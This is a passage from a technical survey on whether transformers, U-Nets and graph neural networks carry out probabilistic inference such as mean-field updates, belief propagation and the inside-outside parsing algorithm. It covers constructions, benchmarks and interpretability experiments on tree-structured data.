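| Query, key, value and output matrices are separate | The key and value matrices are the same, and so are the query and output matrices |
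| The residual stream keeps every layer's output | Each iteration adds a new message to the original word scores and discards the old message |
| Layer normalisation rescales the vector | Softmax turns the label scores into probabilities |
| An MLP follows attention | The basic model has no equivalent |
| Each layer has its own weights | Every iteration uses the same factors |

Repeated inference in one fixed model requires replacing old messages and reusing the same factors, so a standard transformer is further from mean-field inference on these points. Two changes make Wu and Tu's model more like a transformer. Averaging each new message with the previous one has an effect similar to a residual connection. Adding hidden topic variables produces an update of the form softmax(x·Bᵀ)·B, which resembles an MLP with a softmax in the middle and one matrix used twice. This update runs alongside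 attention instead of after it.

### Measured performance

Wu and Tu compared their model with ordinary transformers on datasets of roughly 10,000 to 60,000 training sentences. These are averages over five runs:

| Task and dataset | Measure | Transformer | Probabilistic Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words, Penn Treebank | Perplexity (lower is better) | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Missing words, BLLIP | Perplexity (lower is better) | 101.9 | 123.2 |
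| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | Accuracy | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Parts of speech, Universal Dependencies | Accuracy | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Names in text, CoNLL-2003 | F1 score | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Movie reviews, two classes | Accuracy | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Movie reviews, five classes | Accuracy | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| New sentence structures, COGS | Accuracy | 82.1% | 84.6% |

On most tasks, the probabilistic model had between a fifth and half as many parameters as the transformer. It was clearly worse at predicting missing words and took about three times as long on that task. In preliminary tests on larger datasets, transformers performed significantly better.

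In the sentence that Wu and Tu examined, the model assigned heads with probabilities close to 1, but most of these hidden connections differed from the dependencies that linguists would draw. A variable defined as a word's grammatical head can therefore come to represent something else during training.

In *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer* (2026), Kuang, Wu and Tu later trained versions with up to 400 million parameters. These predicted missing words better than BERT models with the same number of parameters. Part of the gain comes from reusing the factors, which lets the model do more computation per parameter. The Universal Transformer, an ordinary network that also reuses its weights, did better than both.

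### Editing the graph for time series

An explicit graph lets researchers add what they already know about the data. *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an extension called ST-PT. The data consist of several channels, such as temperature and humidity, each divided into short stretches of time. Every stretch has a label variable, and its head can be another stretch in the same channel or the stretch at the same time in another channel.

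They made artificial datasets with a known structure and added a matching piece to the graph. Where one channel followed another after a fixed delay, they added factors between the two channels at that delay. For data with a trend, they added a chain of hidden variables, as in a hidden Markov model. For repeating patterns, they changed the scores between stretches of time according to the known period. The mean squared errors on test data were:

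| Known structure | 150 examples, original graph | 150 examples, added structure | 15,000 examples, original graph | 15,000 examples, added structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.261 | 0.219 | 0.0026 | 0.0023 |
| Repeating pattern | 0.230 | 0.222 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| Trend | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.064 | 0.061 |

The additions helped most when data were scarce, as expected of correct prior knowledge. Removing edges did not help. With 150 examples, the error was 0.262 when Xiong and colleagues deleted all the edges between unrelated channels and 0.261 when they kept them. They infer that the model had already learned to ignore those edges.

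The benefit was small on real data. With 5% of the training data, the trend structure reduced the error on electricity transformer data from 0.619 to 0.601, and the gains on two other datasets were similarly small. With all the training data, it gave no reliable improvement. The original graph forecast less accurately than the best networks from 2023. On road traffic, for example, its average error was 0.446, compared with 0.388 for the best of them.

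The explicit graph had two other uses. The first method generates the factors from a description of the desired data, so each description produces a different graphical model. Across ten datasets and six measures, it had an average rank of 2.8 among eleven methods, and the next best had 3.9. The second method forecasts one stretch at a time, updating its hidden state with a round of inference. On all six datasets and at both forecast lengths, its error was 3% to 15% lower than that of the best of three older step-by-step forecasters. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that it can compete with networks that forecast the whole period at once.

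None of these comparisons shows that the probabilistic interpretation is necessary for the gains. An ordinary transformer could also be given a bias towards positions one period apart, and Xiong and colleagues leave such transfers to future work. They call the original model "mathematically equivalent" to a transformer, whereas Wu and Tu report only a resemblance. The label update that Xiong and colleagues write down also omits the message from words that may have the current word as their head, so it is not the full mean-field update for their graph.

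### Mean field rather than belief propagation

BP could also run on Wu and Tu's graph. Tu's slides, also titled *Probabilistic Transformer*, list BP as a separate algorithm from mean-field inference. To compute the attention weights, mean-field inference averages the table T over the possible labels and then exponentiates the result, whereas BP exponentiates each entry of T before averaging.

For "dogs chase cats", mean field and BP nearly agree in the first round, giving "chase" probabilities of 0.779 and 0.780 of being the head of "dogs". If the entry in T is 4 instead of 2, they differ more, giving 0.926 and 0.872. Standard attention has the mean-field form because it exponentiates a single score that is linear in each word's vector. It also lacks BP's exclusion rule.

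*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) nevertheless interprets attention as approximate loopy BP on a graph that changes with the input, and treats the different weights of successive layers as implicit learning steps. The paper makes no empirical claims for this interpretation but suggests comparing attention weights with the known graphs of artificial data.

The results of Wu and Tu and of Xiong and colleagues concern networks built to approximate mean-field inference in a specified model. They are not evidence that an arbitrary trained transformer runs BP, or even mean-field inference. Wu and Tu warn against using their model directly to interpret transformers. For example, their model requires the key and value matrices to be equal, but imposing this restriction on an ordinary transformer may make it worse at some tasks.

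## Networks designed to run belief propagation

Wu and Tu built a network whose layers are mean-field updates, while other researchers have designed networks around belief propagation (BP). Some take a standard architecture and prove that suitable weights would make it run BP. Others program the BP updates into the network and adjust them through training.

### A U-Net as two passes over a tree

A U-Net takes an image and returns an image of the same size. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image in steps to a small summary, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges the summary to the original size. Skip connections copy the encoder's intermediate results to the decoder. Many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are U-Nets.

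*U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) relates this design to a generative hierarchical model, a tree of variables with L levels below the root. The root is the image's label, the leaves are its d pixels, and the variables between them are hidden. Each variable has S possible values. A node's children are independent given that node. All nodes on a level share the same factors, except that a node's first child may have a different factor from its second.

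The task is to estimate the original pixels from a copy with added Gaussian noise. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the posterior mean of each pixel. Because the graph is a tree, BP computes this mean exactly in one pass up and one pass down.

On a logarithmic scale, a pixel with noisy value z starts with h(s) = −(s − z)²/2 for each possible value s. The upward pass repeats two steps:

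q_v(s) = log Σ_a ψ(s, a) · exp( h_v(a) )

h_parent(s) = the sum of q_v(s) over all children v

Here ψ is the factor between a parent and its child, q_v is the message that node v sends to its parent, and h_v is the evidence from below v. The downward pass starts with b = h at the root and computes

b_v(s) = h_v(s) + log Σ_a ψ(a, s) · exp( b_parent(a) − q_v(a) )

A softmax of b_v gives the belief at v. Subtracting q_v applies BP's exclusion rule.

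The encoder corresponds to the upward pass, and its pooling layers correspond to the sums over children. The decoder corresponds to the downward pass, where copying b from a parent to each child enlarges the image. The downward pass needs both h_v and q_v again, and the skip connections supply them. (Mei calls the encoder's pass downward and the decoder's pass upward.)

Suppose an image has one label and two pixels, each variable is 1 or 2, and each pixel equals the label with probability 0.8. The noisy observations of the pixels are 3.0 and 1.5, which give log-odds in favour of 2 of 1.5 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The pixels' messages to the label are 0.80 and 0, which add up to log-odds of 0.80 for the label.

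On the way down, the second pixel receives 0.47, so it is a 2 with probability 0.61. Subtracting the first pixel's own message leaves 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so its probability stays at 0.82. Without the skip connection that carries q, the decoder could not make this subtraction, and the first pixel's probability would rise to 0.88 with no new evidence.

### The size of the network and the training set

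A network of rectifiers cannot compute the logarithm of a sum of exponentials exactly. Mei replaces each of these functions with a small network that has two hidden layers of width D. No estimated pixel is wrong by more than δ, for any noisy image, if

D = 4 · S³ · K² · d · 18^L / δ (before rounding)

where every factor entry lies between 1/K and K. For an image of 27 pixels with two values each, three levels of three children, K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a width of about 200 million. A much smaller network might suffice, since the formula is only an upper bound on the width needed.

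The bound on training data is also loose, but it grows polynomially with the number of pixels, d. If each variable takes two values, K is constant, and every node has the same number m ≥ 3 of children, then about L²·m·d⁸/ε⁶ examples are enough for a root-mean-square error of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of pixels can therefore multiply the bound by 256 or slightly more.

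Mei's network differs from the U-Nets used in practice. Its convolutions apply a function to each position separately, whereas ordinary convolutions combine neighbouring positions. Its normalisation subtracts the largest entry of each vector, and its input contains a squared distance for every possible pixel value.

### What the U-Net theorem leaves open

Mei's data bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training error, but gradient descent may not find them. Mei cites earlier work that found hierarchical data for which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, because useful correlations are absent. Mei's analysis does not capture this failure because it leaves out optimisation.

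The theorem shows only that a suitable network can be constructed and that, under ideal training, the trained network's outputs are close to the exact posterior means.

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) introduced the idea that denoising on a tree has an upward and a downward pass. It left open whether trained U-Nets approximate BP. The paper uses the Random Hierarchy Model, a tree in which each feature can produce only a few combinations of lower-level features. Mei's theorem does not cover this model, because the theorem requires every factor entry to be at least 1/K and forbidden combinations have entries of zero.

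Sclocchi and colleagues also tested a trained diffusion model. They added noise to ImageNet photographs, used the model to remove it, and compared the results with the originals. With little noise, only details changed. When they added noise for about half of the full noising time, the image's class changed abruptly, for example from a leopard to a wolf, while some details of the original remained. BP on the Random Hierarchy Model predicts the same pattern.

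That match supports the claim that images have a hierarchical structure. It reveals little about the network's internal steps, because any accurate denoiser for such data would behave the same way. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) makes this equivalence explicit by treating exact BP as a stand-in for a network that generalises perfectly.

Mei suggests using interpretability methods to check whether the layers of pretrained U-Nets, such as those in Stable Diffusion, have the roles the theory assigns them. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cites Mei's proof that U-Nets can approximate BP, but that proof is about the architecture rather than trained networks. A direct test would be to find q_v in a trained U-Net's skip connections, change it, and check whether every pixel below v changes as the downward equation predicts.

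### A parser inside a transformer

Unlike a U-Net's tree, which has a fixed shape, the grammatical tree of a sentence has to be inferred. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a sentence by repeatedly replacing one symbol with two others, such as a sentence with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and then replacing each remaining symbol with a word. Each replacement has a probability. A 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion possible binary trees, but only 325 spans of consecutive words.

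The inside-outside algorithm works with spans to avoid listing the trees. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A produces exactly the words from i to j:

α(A, i, j) = Σ_{B,C} Σ_k P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j)

The sum over k covers every place to split the span in two. The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of the rest of the sentence with A in place of the span. Multiplying α by β and dividing by the probability of the whole sentence gives the posterior probability that the span is an A. α and β have the same roles as BP's upward and downward messages, with an added sum over tree shapes. As in BP, β leaves out the evidence inside the span.

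*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make a transformer run the inside-outside algorithm. Each position stores the inside probabilities of the spans that begin or end there. In the first half of the network, layer ℓ handles all spans whose endpoints are ℓ positions apart, so the computation moves from short spans to long ones. The second half computes the outside probabilities from long spans to short ones.

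In the main calculation, an attention head takes a product of the vectors stored at the two ends of a span, weighted by the probabilities of the grammar's rules for one symbol A. The resulting attention score is the new inside probability, whereas the attention weights in the previous section were probabilities of a connection. The construction uses a rectifier in place of softmax, because softmax would rescale the scores at each position and lose their absolute size.

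For a grammar with N symbols and sentences of up to L words, the more economical version needs 2L − 1 layers, N heads per layer and 2NL + 1 numbers per position. The grammar that Zhao and colleagues use comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English sentences, and has about 1,600 symbols. They reduce the cost by keeping only the most common symbols and compressing their probabilities:

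| Network for a 25-word sentence | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full construction | 49 | 1,600 | 80,001 |
| Reduced construction | about 50 | 15 | 1,000 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The reduced version parses less well than the full algorithm, with a per-sentence F1 score of 71.3% compared with 78.8%. F1 measures how well the parser's spans match the hand-made parses. Perplexity for a missing word in sentences generated from the grammar rises from 50.8 to 55.5. A rule that always branches to the right scores below 40% on the parsing task, so the reduced parser keeps most of the useful structure.

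Zhao and colleagues conclude that models of moderate size, such as BERT, can approximately run the algorithm. The number of heads and the width support this conclusion, but the depth does not, because the reduced network still needs about two layers per word, or about 100 for a 50-word sentence. BERT would have to handle spans of many lengths in each layer, and the construction doesn't include a way to do this.

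Zhao and colleagues also prove that inside-outside gives the lowest possible loss for predicting missing words when a grammar of this kind generated the text, which they take as a reason why training might favour the algorithm. But the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so the theorem is a reason to expect trained networks to match the algorithm's outputs, not its steps. They also trained models on such text and used probes to read span probabilities from the activations, which is evidence that the models' beliefs can be read.

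### Decoders with learned weights

Researchers can program the updates of belief propagation (BP) into a network, so training doesn't have to discover them. Training may then change the updates enough that they are no longer BP.

Error-correcting codes provide an early example. A parity-check code adds redundant bits so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of ones. Each group is a factor, called a check. If l_v is the log-odds that bit v is 0, judged from the received signal alone, BP alternates between two messages:

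message from bit v to check c = l_v + the sum of the messages to v from its other checks

message from check c to bit v = 2·atanh( the product of tanh(half the message) over the check's other bits )

Unrolling turns a fixed number of rounds of belief propagation (BP) into the layers of a network. In *Learning to decode linear codes using deep learning* (2016), Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein learned weights on the edges of this graph for high-density codes, according to Garcia Satorras and Welling. In a decoder of this kind, the learned weights multiply the terms of the first sum, and setting them all to 1 gives plain BP.

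The small spin models from earlier show what a weight can do. Here each spin multiplies every incoming message by the same weight before adding it. All couplings are 1, and only spin 1 has a field, also of 1:

| Calculation | Chain: spin 1 | Chain: spin 2 | Chain: spin 3 | Triangle: spin 1 | Triangle: spins 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact means | 0.762 | 0.580 | 0.442 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
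| Weight 1 (plain BP) | 0.762 | 0.580 | 0.442 | 0.950 | 0.884 |
| Weight 0.75 | 0.762 | 0.460 | 0.267 | 0.872 | 0.694 |

On the triangle, a weight of 0.75 reduces the error at every spin because it discounts evidence that the cycle causes to be counted more than once. The chain has no such repetition, so the same weight discards real evidence. No single weight gives exact results on the triangle. Spin 1 should receive nothing from its neighbours, which would require a weight of 0, but then spins 2 and 3 would receive no evidence from spin 1.

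Separate weights for each direction could correct all three spins while the evidence (the field) stays on spin 1, but they would be wrong if it moved to spin 2. Trained weights therefore correct BP for a particular graph and a typical pattern of evidence. A message of 0.66 in a weighted decoder is no longer half the log-odds given the evidence on one side of an edge, even when the network's final answer is more accurate than BP's.

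Whatever its weights, the decoder still makes the same errors for every codeword if the channel distorts them in the same way. Switching to a different codeword changes the sign of l_v wherever the two differ. Each check contains an even number of changed bits, so its message to a bit changes sign exactly when that bit has changed. The weighted sums preserve this pattern. Because of this symmetry, training on the all-zeros codeword covers the others.

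### Graph neural networks trained to infer

The two graph neural networks of Yoon and colleagues keep BP's graph but learn the update itself. The version with a node for each message computes

m(i→j) = M( the sum of h(k→i) over the other neighbours k ≠ j, e_ij )

new h(i→j) = U( old h(i→j), m(i→j) )

Here h is a list of five numbers, and e_ij describes the edge, including its coupling. M is a small network of rectifiers, and U is a gated recurrent unit, which mixes the old state with new information. The other version keeps one state per variable and computes M(h_i, h_j, e_ij) for each edge.

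Yoon and colleagues give no setting that recovers plain BP. The message version could come close if one of the five numbers held the BP message on the log-odds scale, M approximated the atanh formula and U discarded the old value. Nothing in the training favors this, because the loss compares only the final marginals with the exact ones, which they computed by listing all 512 states of each nine-variable model. They trained on 1,300 such models, 100 for each of 13 types of graph.

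On graphs without cycles, where BP is exact, the trained networks were accurate but not exact. On graphs with cycles, BP's accuracy fell much faster than theirs. However, BP did better on the larger, 16-variable graphs when there was only one cycle, and the message version lost its large advantage when almost every pair of variables was connected. These tests date from 2019 and used models that are very small by current standards.

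The version with one state per variable performed about as well as the version with messages, and slightly better at finding the most probable joint state. Explicitly excluding the recipient's message therefore gave no measurable benefit. Either the simpler network learned to subtract that message, or it found a procedure that works without the subtraction.

The five numbers have no fixed meaning. A trained decoder converts the final states into probabilities, but the intermediate states need not be probabilities. Yoon and colleagues leave the search for regularities in the learned algorithm to future work.

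### Corrections added to BP messages

Garcia Satorras and Welling keep the BP update and add a learned correction after every round. In their Neural Enhanced BP, a graph neural network receives the BP messages, and two further functions, f_s and f_u, use its output to change each message μ from a factor to a variable:

new μ = f_s · μ + f_u

f_s is a single positive number, and f_u is a list of positive numbers, one for each value of the variable. If f_u is zero, the method is plain BP, because multiplying a whole message by one number has no effect after rescaling. For example, tripling the message (0.6, 0.4) leaves it at (0.6, 0.4), but adding (0.2, 0) changes it to (0.67, 0.33). The training loss includes a penalty that encourages small values of f_u.

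They tested the method on square grids of 16 spins. To imitate an imperfect model, they added weak couplings between all pairs of spins, with random sizes between 0 and u, and hid them from the algorithms. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true marginals after ten rounds, where lower is better:

| Method | u = 0 (correct graph) | u = 0.2 | u = 0.4 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
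| BP | 0.0190 | 0.0711 | 0.2081 | 0.3121 |
| BP with damping | 0.0055 | 0.0519 | 0.1318 | 0.1961 |
| Graph neural network alone | 0.0141 | 0.0570 | 0.1170 | 0.1659 |
| Neural Enhanced BP | 0.0091 | 0.0509 | 0.1057 | 0.1697 |

With the correct graph, damping alone reduced BP's error more than the neural correction did. The correction was most useful when the graph was moderately wrong. At u = 0.8, the BP messages were so misleading that the network did slightly better without them. Neither of the paper's two experiments used a tree. The method doesn't force f_u to be zero on a tree, so training could make it less accurate there, where BP is exact.

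The other experiment used a 96-bit code on a channel with occasional bursts of strong noise. Neural Enhanced BP nearly matched ordinary BP when there were no bursts and made fewer errors when there were. The graph neural network alone did poorly when bursts were weak or absent.

In this experiment, a correction could have a clear probabilistic meaning. Suppose the sender transmits bits as −1 and +1, the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the receiver measures 5. If the noise is always Gaussian, the log-odds in favour of +1 are 10, which is near certainty. But if 5% of bits also receive a burst of noise with a standard deviation of 5, a burst is the likelier explanation for the measurement, and the log-odds are only 0.43. A network that learned to weaken such extreme signals would in effect be running BP with a factor that models the noise better.

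The error rates that Garcia Satorras and Welling report do not show whether their network learned this. They also compared it with a version of BP that allows for bursts by assuming a larger Gaussian variance. In the example, that version would still give log-odds of about 7. BP with the correct burst probabilities would be a stronger comparison, and the network's corrected messages could be checked one by one against the messages BP computes.

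### The price of keeping BP's guarantees

Garcia Satorras and Welling describe the method in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks* (Kuck and colleagues, 2020) as a strict generalisation of belief propagation (BP). It stays closer to BP than their own method, whose learned messages need not follow BP's rules.

A learned form of damping illustrates how a generalisation can keep BP's fixed points. Write B(m) for the messages that BP would send next on the log-odds scale, and let g be a learned function with g(0) = 0. The update is

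new m = m + g( B(m) − m )

Setting g(x) = x gives plain BP, and g(x) = x/2 gives ordinary damping. At a fixed point of BP, B(m) − m is zero, so the update leaves the messages unchanged for any learned g. If g is zero only at zero, the new update has no other fixed points. On a tree, the method is therefore exact whenever it converges.

But this guarantee also preserves BP's errors. The triangle of spins has only one BP fixed point, at which spin 1 has a mean of 0.950, so no choice of g can bring the converged answer closer to the true mean of 0.762. Learned damping can make BP converge faster, or converge where it would otherwise cycle, but correcting the converged marginals requires changing the fixed points or adding a separate correction at the end.

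The designs also differ in how they respond when someone renumbers the variables of the same graph, which leaves BP's answers unchanged apart from their order:

| Design | Setting for plain BP | BP's fixed points after training | Effect of renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with edge weights | All weights equal 1 | Generally lost | None if the weights move with their edges |
| Yoon and colleagues | None given | No guarantee | None |
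| Neural Enhanced BP | f_u = 0 | Generally lost | None on average |
| Learned damping | g(x) = x | Kept | None if all edges share g |

Yoon and colleagues start every state at zero and use the same functions throughout the graph, so renumbering the nodes only reorders the outputs. Neural Enhanced BP starts its hidden states at random, so two runs on the same graph can give slightly different answers. A decoder with learned edge weights is tied to the code it was trained on, because it has no weights for a graph with different edges.

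None of these designs guarantees convergence for every setting of its parameters. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the hidden states changed less in later rounds, which suggests but does not prove that they were converging. A decoder with separate weights for each round does not repeat a single update, so it has no fixed point in the usual sense.

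## Transformers trained on tree-structured data, compared with exact inference

An ordinary transformer has no belief propagation (BP) updates built in, so any resemblance to BP must come from training. Data generated by a tree of hidden variables is useful for testing this resemblance, because BP then gives the exact posterior for every input.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, using a tree with a fixed shape. Other researchers have trained transformers on grammars in which each sentence has its own tree. That problem is harder, and the results are less conclusive.

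### A tree with an adjustable filter

Garnier-Brun and colleagues generate each sequence from a root symbol, which has four possible values. Every symbol produces a pair of symbols, and after four rounds the tree's 16 leaves form the sequence that the network receives. The probability M(a → b, c) that symbol a produces the pair (b, c) is random but the same at every node. Each of the 16 possible pairs has only one possible parent, so the leaves determine every hidden symbol, including the root.

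A filter removes correlations from the upper levels of the tree. At filter level k, the 2^k symbols that lie k steps below the root become independent given the root, but each keeps its original probabilities. Everything below them is unchanged. With k = 0 the tree is complete, with k = 2 it consists of four separate blocks of four leaves under one root, and with k = 4 all 16 leaves are independent given the root. Each filter level has its own factor graph and therefore its own version of BP.

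A tree with just a root and two leaves shows why this makes a strong test. Suppose the root is A or B with equal probability. A produces AA with probability 0.8 and BB with probability 0.2, while B produces AB or BA with probability 0.5 each. In the full data, BB proves that the root is A. The filtered data has the same probabilities for each leaf but makes the leaves independent. BB then has probability 0.04 if the root is A and 0.25 if it is B, so the root is B with probability 0.86. The two versions of BP find the root this often:

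| Algorithm | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| BP for the full tree | 100% | 59% |
| BP for the filtered tree | 90% | 69.5% |

A network that has learned exact inference for the filtered data should answer B when given BB, even in the full data, where that answer is always wrong. A network can't pass this test through good performance alone, because it has to make the errors that its training data imply.

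The transformer had four layers, each with one attention head, and used a vector of 128 numbers at each position. It learned either to name the root from all 16 leaves (root classification) or to fill in one hidden leaf from the other 15 (masked prediction). The main experiments trained on 131,072 or 262,144 of about 4.3 billion possible sequences, so the network could not have stored the answers.

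### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

With enough data, the networks reached the best possible accuracy on both tasks. In the filtering test, networks that learned root classification from filtered data were as accurate on the full data as BP for their training filter, although full-tree BP would have identified every root correctly. Networks trained on the full data matched full-tree BP on filtered sequences, even though full-tree BP is not optimal there.

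Garnier-Brun and colleagues also found only small Kullback-Leibler divergences between the networks' predicted probabilities and BP's marginals. Because the training data contained correct symbols but no probabilities, they take this agreement as strong evidence that the networks perform exact inference. But exact probabilities give the lowest average training loss, so agreement on typical sequences shows only that training succeeded.

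They also tested masked prediction on sequences of uniformly random symbols, which are very unlike the training data. The predictions still correlated strongly with BP's marginals but were more scattered. A network running BP exactly would show no scatter on any input, so the learned computation is an approximation that works best on inputs like its training data.

The filtering test rules out many shortcuts, but it doesn't distinguish BP from other exact methods. Every sequence of 16 leaves is possible at every filter level, so the training distribution defines a posterior for each sequence, and any method that computes this posterior accurately would pass.

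Simple alternatives to BP exist for these data. For root classification on the full tree, a program could look up the parent of each pair of leaves, then the parent of each pair of parents, and reach the root after 15 lookups. BP's upward messages give the same symbols, each with certainty. With a filter, the program could look up the symbol at the top of each block, still with certainty, and handle uncertainty only when it combines these symbols in one weighted sum, as the softmax unit described earlier does.

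For masked prediction on the full tree, a program could try each of the four possible symbols and follow the path from the leaf to the root. For each symbol, it would multiply the root's probability by the probabilities of the four branchings on the path. The four products, rescaled to sum to one, are the exact posterior, and the program would compute them without sending messages down the tree.

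### The order in which the levels appear

During training on the full tree, the network's predictions first came closest to BP for the most heavily filtered data, in which all the leaves are independent given the root. They then moved towards BP for each weaker filter in turn, until they matched BP for the full tree. In masked prediction, accuracy rose in clear steps. Accuracy on heavily filtered test sequences rose at first, then fell, because the network began to rely on long-range correlations that those sequences lack.

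Garnier-Brun and colleagues note that this order fits earlier work in which networks learned the strongest correlations first. Correlations between nearby leaves are easier to detect, so a network could learn the levels in this order whether or not it eventually ran BP. The long-range correlations were especially slow to learn without root labels. Masked prediction took about 1,000 passes through the data to approach the optimum, compared with about 10 for root classification.

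### Attention maps and readouts

In the networks trained on masked prediction, the attention patterns matched the structure of the tree. When the leaves were independent given the root, the average attention weights were almost uniform. With weaker filters, the attention maps showed blocks up to about the size of those the filter left intact. On the full tree, early layers attended mostly to neighbouring leaves and later layers to larger groups, as they would if each layer combined pairs of blocks from the layer before. The maps were less clear in networks trained on root classification, which can spread the information over all 16 positions.

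Garnier-Brun and colleagues then froze a network trained on masked prediction and trained readouts to identify a leaf's ancestors from the vector at that leaf. They used a separate readout, a small network with 64 hidden units, for each combination of layer and ancestor. After the first layer, the readouts could identify the parent well but not the higher ancestors. Each further layer let them identify one more ancestor.

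They checked that the readouts were not computing the ancestors themselves. Each readout takes only one position as input, so it can't identify a high ancestor unless attention has brought in information from the rest of the block. The layers also kept the same order when the readouts were trained on only the first and last positions, although accuracy fell somewhat. In networks trained on filtered data, the readouts could recover ancestors only up to the filter.

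These results show that the network builds larger blocks in later layers. But a lookup program working upwards would produce the same ancestors in the same order. The readouts were also trained to predict the correct symbol, which is certain when all the leaves are visible, so they did not test whether the network stores the right probabilities when an ancestor is uncertain. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) studies similar fixed trees using attention statistics and the main directions of variation in the activations. These measurements describe how layers differ but do not identify messages.

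### How BP's answer fits into four layers

The simplest schedule for BP, one round per layer, cannot explain masked prediction. Evidence from the most distant leaf has to cross seven factors, four on the way up and three on the way down, so it would need seven layers, but the network has four. This network is a counterexample to Coppola's claim that the diameter of the factor graph determines how deep a transformer must be.

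Garnier-Brun and colleagues prove that four layers are nevertheless enough. In their construction, each position stores the upward message for the block that contains it. The block starts as a single leaf and doubles in size at every layer. Attention, which depends only on position, fetches the message m̄ from the neighbouring block of the same size. The MLP then combines the two messages into the upward message for the two blocks' parent.

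Extra memory replaces the downward pass. Each position also keeps a table R(a, s), with one entry for each symbol a that the current ancestor could be and each symbol s that the leaf itself could be. When the block is the left child of its parent, each layer computes

new R(a, s) = Σ_{b,c} M(a → b, c) · R(b, s) · m̄(c)

At the root, summing over a with the root's probabilities as weights gives the posterior for s. The table has 16 entries, whereas a BP message has four. The construction needs 28 of the 128 numbers available at each position.

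The MLP also has to multiply numbers, which a layer of rectifiers can't do exactly. The construction uses the identity x·y = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²) and approximates each square with line segments.

This construction runs only the upward half of BP. R is not a BP message, because it depends on both the ancestor and the leaf. In effect, R covers all the candidates for the leaf in parallel, much like the rival program for masked prediction. The final answer is still the same as BP's.

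Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that the construction "does not represent an exact explanation of the trained transformer computation". For example, it keeps information about position and symbols separate, which training did not require. It also assigns one layer to each level, but this is not necessary. In root classification, networks with fewer than four layers also reached the optimal accuracy, and only the one-layer network used its training data inefficiently.

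### Grammars with a different tree for each string

When the shape of the tree is unknown, fixed attention to neighbouring blocks no longer matches the structure. The inside-outside algorithm then replaces BP because it also sums over tree shapes. Zhao and colleagues built this algorithm into a transformer by hand.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on artificial grammars of this kind. Each grammar has seven levels, and every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level. The strings are typically 200 to 350 tokens long. The hardest grammars have only three symbols per level, so a short piece of text can have many possible origins.

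The models learned to predict the next token almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained linear readouts to identify each token's ancestors from the last layer's vectors at all positions. For their hardest grammar, they report:

| Network | Divergence from the true next-token distribution | Ancestor one level up | Ancestor three levels up | Ancestor just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
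| Standard GPT-2 | 0.00455 | 100% | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 0.00043 | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa (trained on masked tokens) | not measured | 100% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Random weights | not measured | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

DeBERTa did worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a missing token from about 20 surrounding tokens, so it rarely needs to work out the whole tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used sequences of only 16 tokens, and a network trained to fill in masked tokens did learn every level.

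The vectors at or next to the end of a subtree were enough to identify the subtree's symbol. Even after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average effect of distance on attention, tokens at the end of one subtree attended most to the ends of adjacent subtrees. A parser needs this pattern because, to join a span ending at position i with the next span, which ends at j, it has to bring the result stored at i to j. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models use something like dynamic programming.

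The network with fixed attention complicates that conclusion. Each of its heads averages over a set number of previous tokens regardless of the text, so it cannot selectively attend to the ends of subtrees. Yet ancestors could be read from it as well as from the best network in the table, and it predicted better than standard GPT-2. Attention to subtree boundaries is therefore not necessary for readable ancestors or fairly accurate predictions, although the most accurate predictions came from attention that could depend on the text.

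Allen-Zhu and Li also acknowledge that they cannot tell which algorithm the models run, because the same dynamic program has exponentially many implementations. Without a specific implementation, there is no schedule of intermediate steps to compare with the layers.

Another experiment tested models on prefixes in which some symbols had been changed. Models trained on clean data gave grammatical completions only about 30% of the time. The exact posterior is undefined for most of these prefixes, because they have probability zero under the grammar. Models trained on data that included some faulty strings completed clean prefixes correctly but kept making errors after a faulty prefix. With no prefix, they produced faulty strings about as often as such strings appeared in the training data. Exact inference on a mixture of clean and faulty strings would do the same, because one error in the prefix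 shows that the string is faulty.

### The most probable parse

A network can predict the next token accurately without being able to find the best parse. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained transformers to produce a sentence's most probable parse directly. Their standard was the CKY algorithm, which finds this parse exactly. CKY works through the spans of a sentence as inside-outside does, but keeps the best option where inside-outside adds up all of them.

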